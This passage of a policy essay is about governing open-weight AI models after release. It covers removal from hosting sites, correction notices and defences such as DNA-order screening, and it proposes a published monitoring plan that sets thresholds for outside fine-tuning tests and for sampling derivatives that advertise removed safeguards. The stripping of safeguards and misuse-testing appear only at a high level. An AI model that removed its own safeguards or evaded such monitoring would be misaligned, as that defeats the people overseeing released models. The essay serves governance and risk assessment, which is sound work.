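Removing a model from hosting sites is the closest equivalent to banning the movement of an insect. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat sites such as Hugging Face as intermediaries with their own governance problems, because these sites offer easy access to models that users upload. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. An ancestry test could help the site recognise the re-uploaded copy.

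A developer that takes down its own model should leave the page up with an explanation and a list of known problems. Otherwise, people who find a copy elsewhere have no obvious place to learn why the developer removed the original.

The developer can also publish a corrected version, but users need not adopt it. Some won't hear about it, and others will have built products on the old version and won't want to retest them. Corrections are therefore most useful against accidental harm, such as bad medical advice caused by a flaw in the model, because most users would want the flaw fixed. Someone who uses the model to write malware has no reason to install a safer one. Developers could reach more users by inviting them to leave an email address for safety notices when they download the weights.

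If a developer concludes after release that a model was too dangerous to publish, other people can still strengthen defenses against its misuse. Software companies can fix flaws and get the fixes installed sooner. Firms that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon.

Such defences work whichever model an attacker uses, so nobody has to trace the model. Like weeding around a rare plant, they protect a particular target but leave the source of the danger in place. Their cost falls mostly on people who had no part in the release. When a company abroad publishes a model that is better at hacking, a small hospital may have to replace old equipment and may not have the money to do so.

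### A monitoring plan to publish at release

Nobody can recall released weights, so monitoring can mainly change decisions about the next release. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted baselines, with thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. A developer could publish both in advance. The plan below is for a hypothetical model that does poorly on biology tests, even after fine-tuning, but can turn some published security fixes into working attacks.

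| Prediction at release | What to measure | What would change the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that costs up to $100,000 will not raise the biology score above 30% | An outside team attacks the same weights every six months | Any score above 30%: no stronger weights until the developer has filtered its training data and repeated the test |
| At most 5% of hosted derivatives will advertise removed safeguards | A random sample of 400 derivatives every three months | More than 10% in two samples running: hosted access only for the first six months |
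| Attacks will not follow security fixes any sooner than in the year before release | Median days from a fix to the first recorded attack | A fall of one-third: defenders get the next model three months before the weights come out |
| Half of the companies serving the model will install a correction within 60 days | The version that each company serves | Less than a quarter: the next risk assessment gives no credit for corrections |

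The first row matters most, because it measures the model itself and doesn't depend on anyone reporting harm. It resembles experiments in which researchers plant a native species near an established insect to see what happens. The second row depends on sampling, and covers only what people choose to publish. With 400 derivatives and a true rate of 5%, the result would usually fall within about two percentage points of the truth, so chance would be very unlikely to produce a reading above 10%.

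The third row cannot show which model caused the change, but it doesn't need to. If attacks have become faster for any reason, defenders need more time before the next capable model arrives. The thresholds and intervals are both judgements, and CAISI, the NIST centre behind the workshops, lists the right frequency of monitoring among its open questions. A developer should therefore give its reasons for each number, so that critics can dispute the numbers before the results come in.

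The plan also needs funding that will continue even if the developer loses interest. On the day of release, the developer could pay the cost of five years of monitoring into an account controlled by a university or public institute. One per cent of a $200 million training budget would provide $2 million. The university or institute would choose the testers and publish the results without the developer's permission, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Smaller developers could pool their money or rely on public funds, as New Zealand's weed researchers do.

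The plan fits naturally in the model card, the document that accompanies a model on its hosting page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines 500 cards and argues that they should work together with licences and acceptable-use policies. With a monitoring plan in the card, users could also see where to report problems and find corrections.

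Finally, the plan should say what happens if nobody does the monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could avoid crossing any threshold by letting the surveys lapse, just as the insects in New Zealand that nobody surveyed have no record of harm. A missed survey should count as a crossed threshold and delay the next release until someone completes it.
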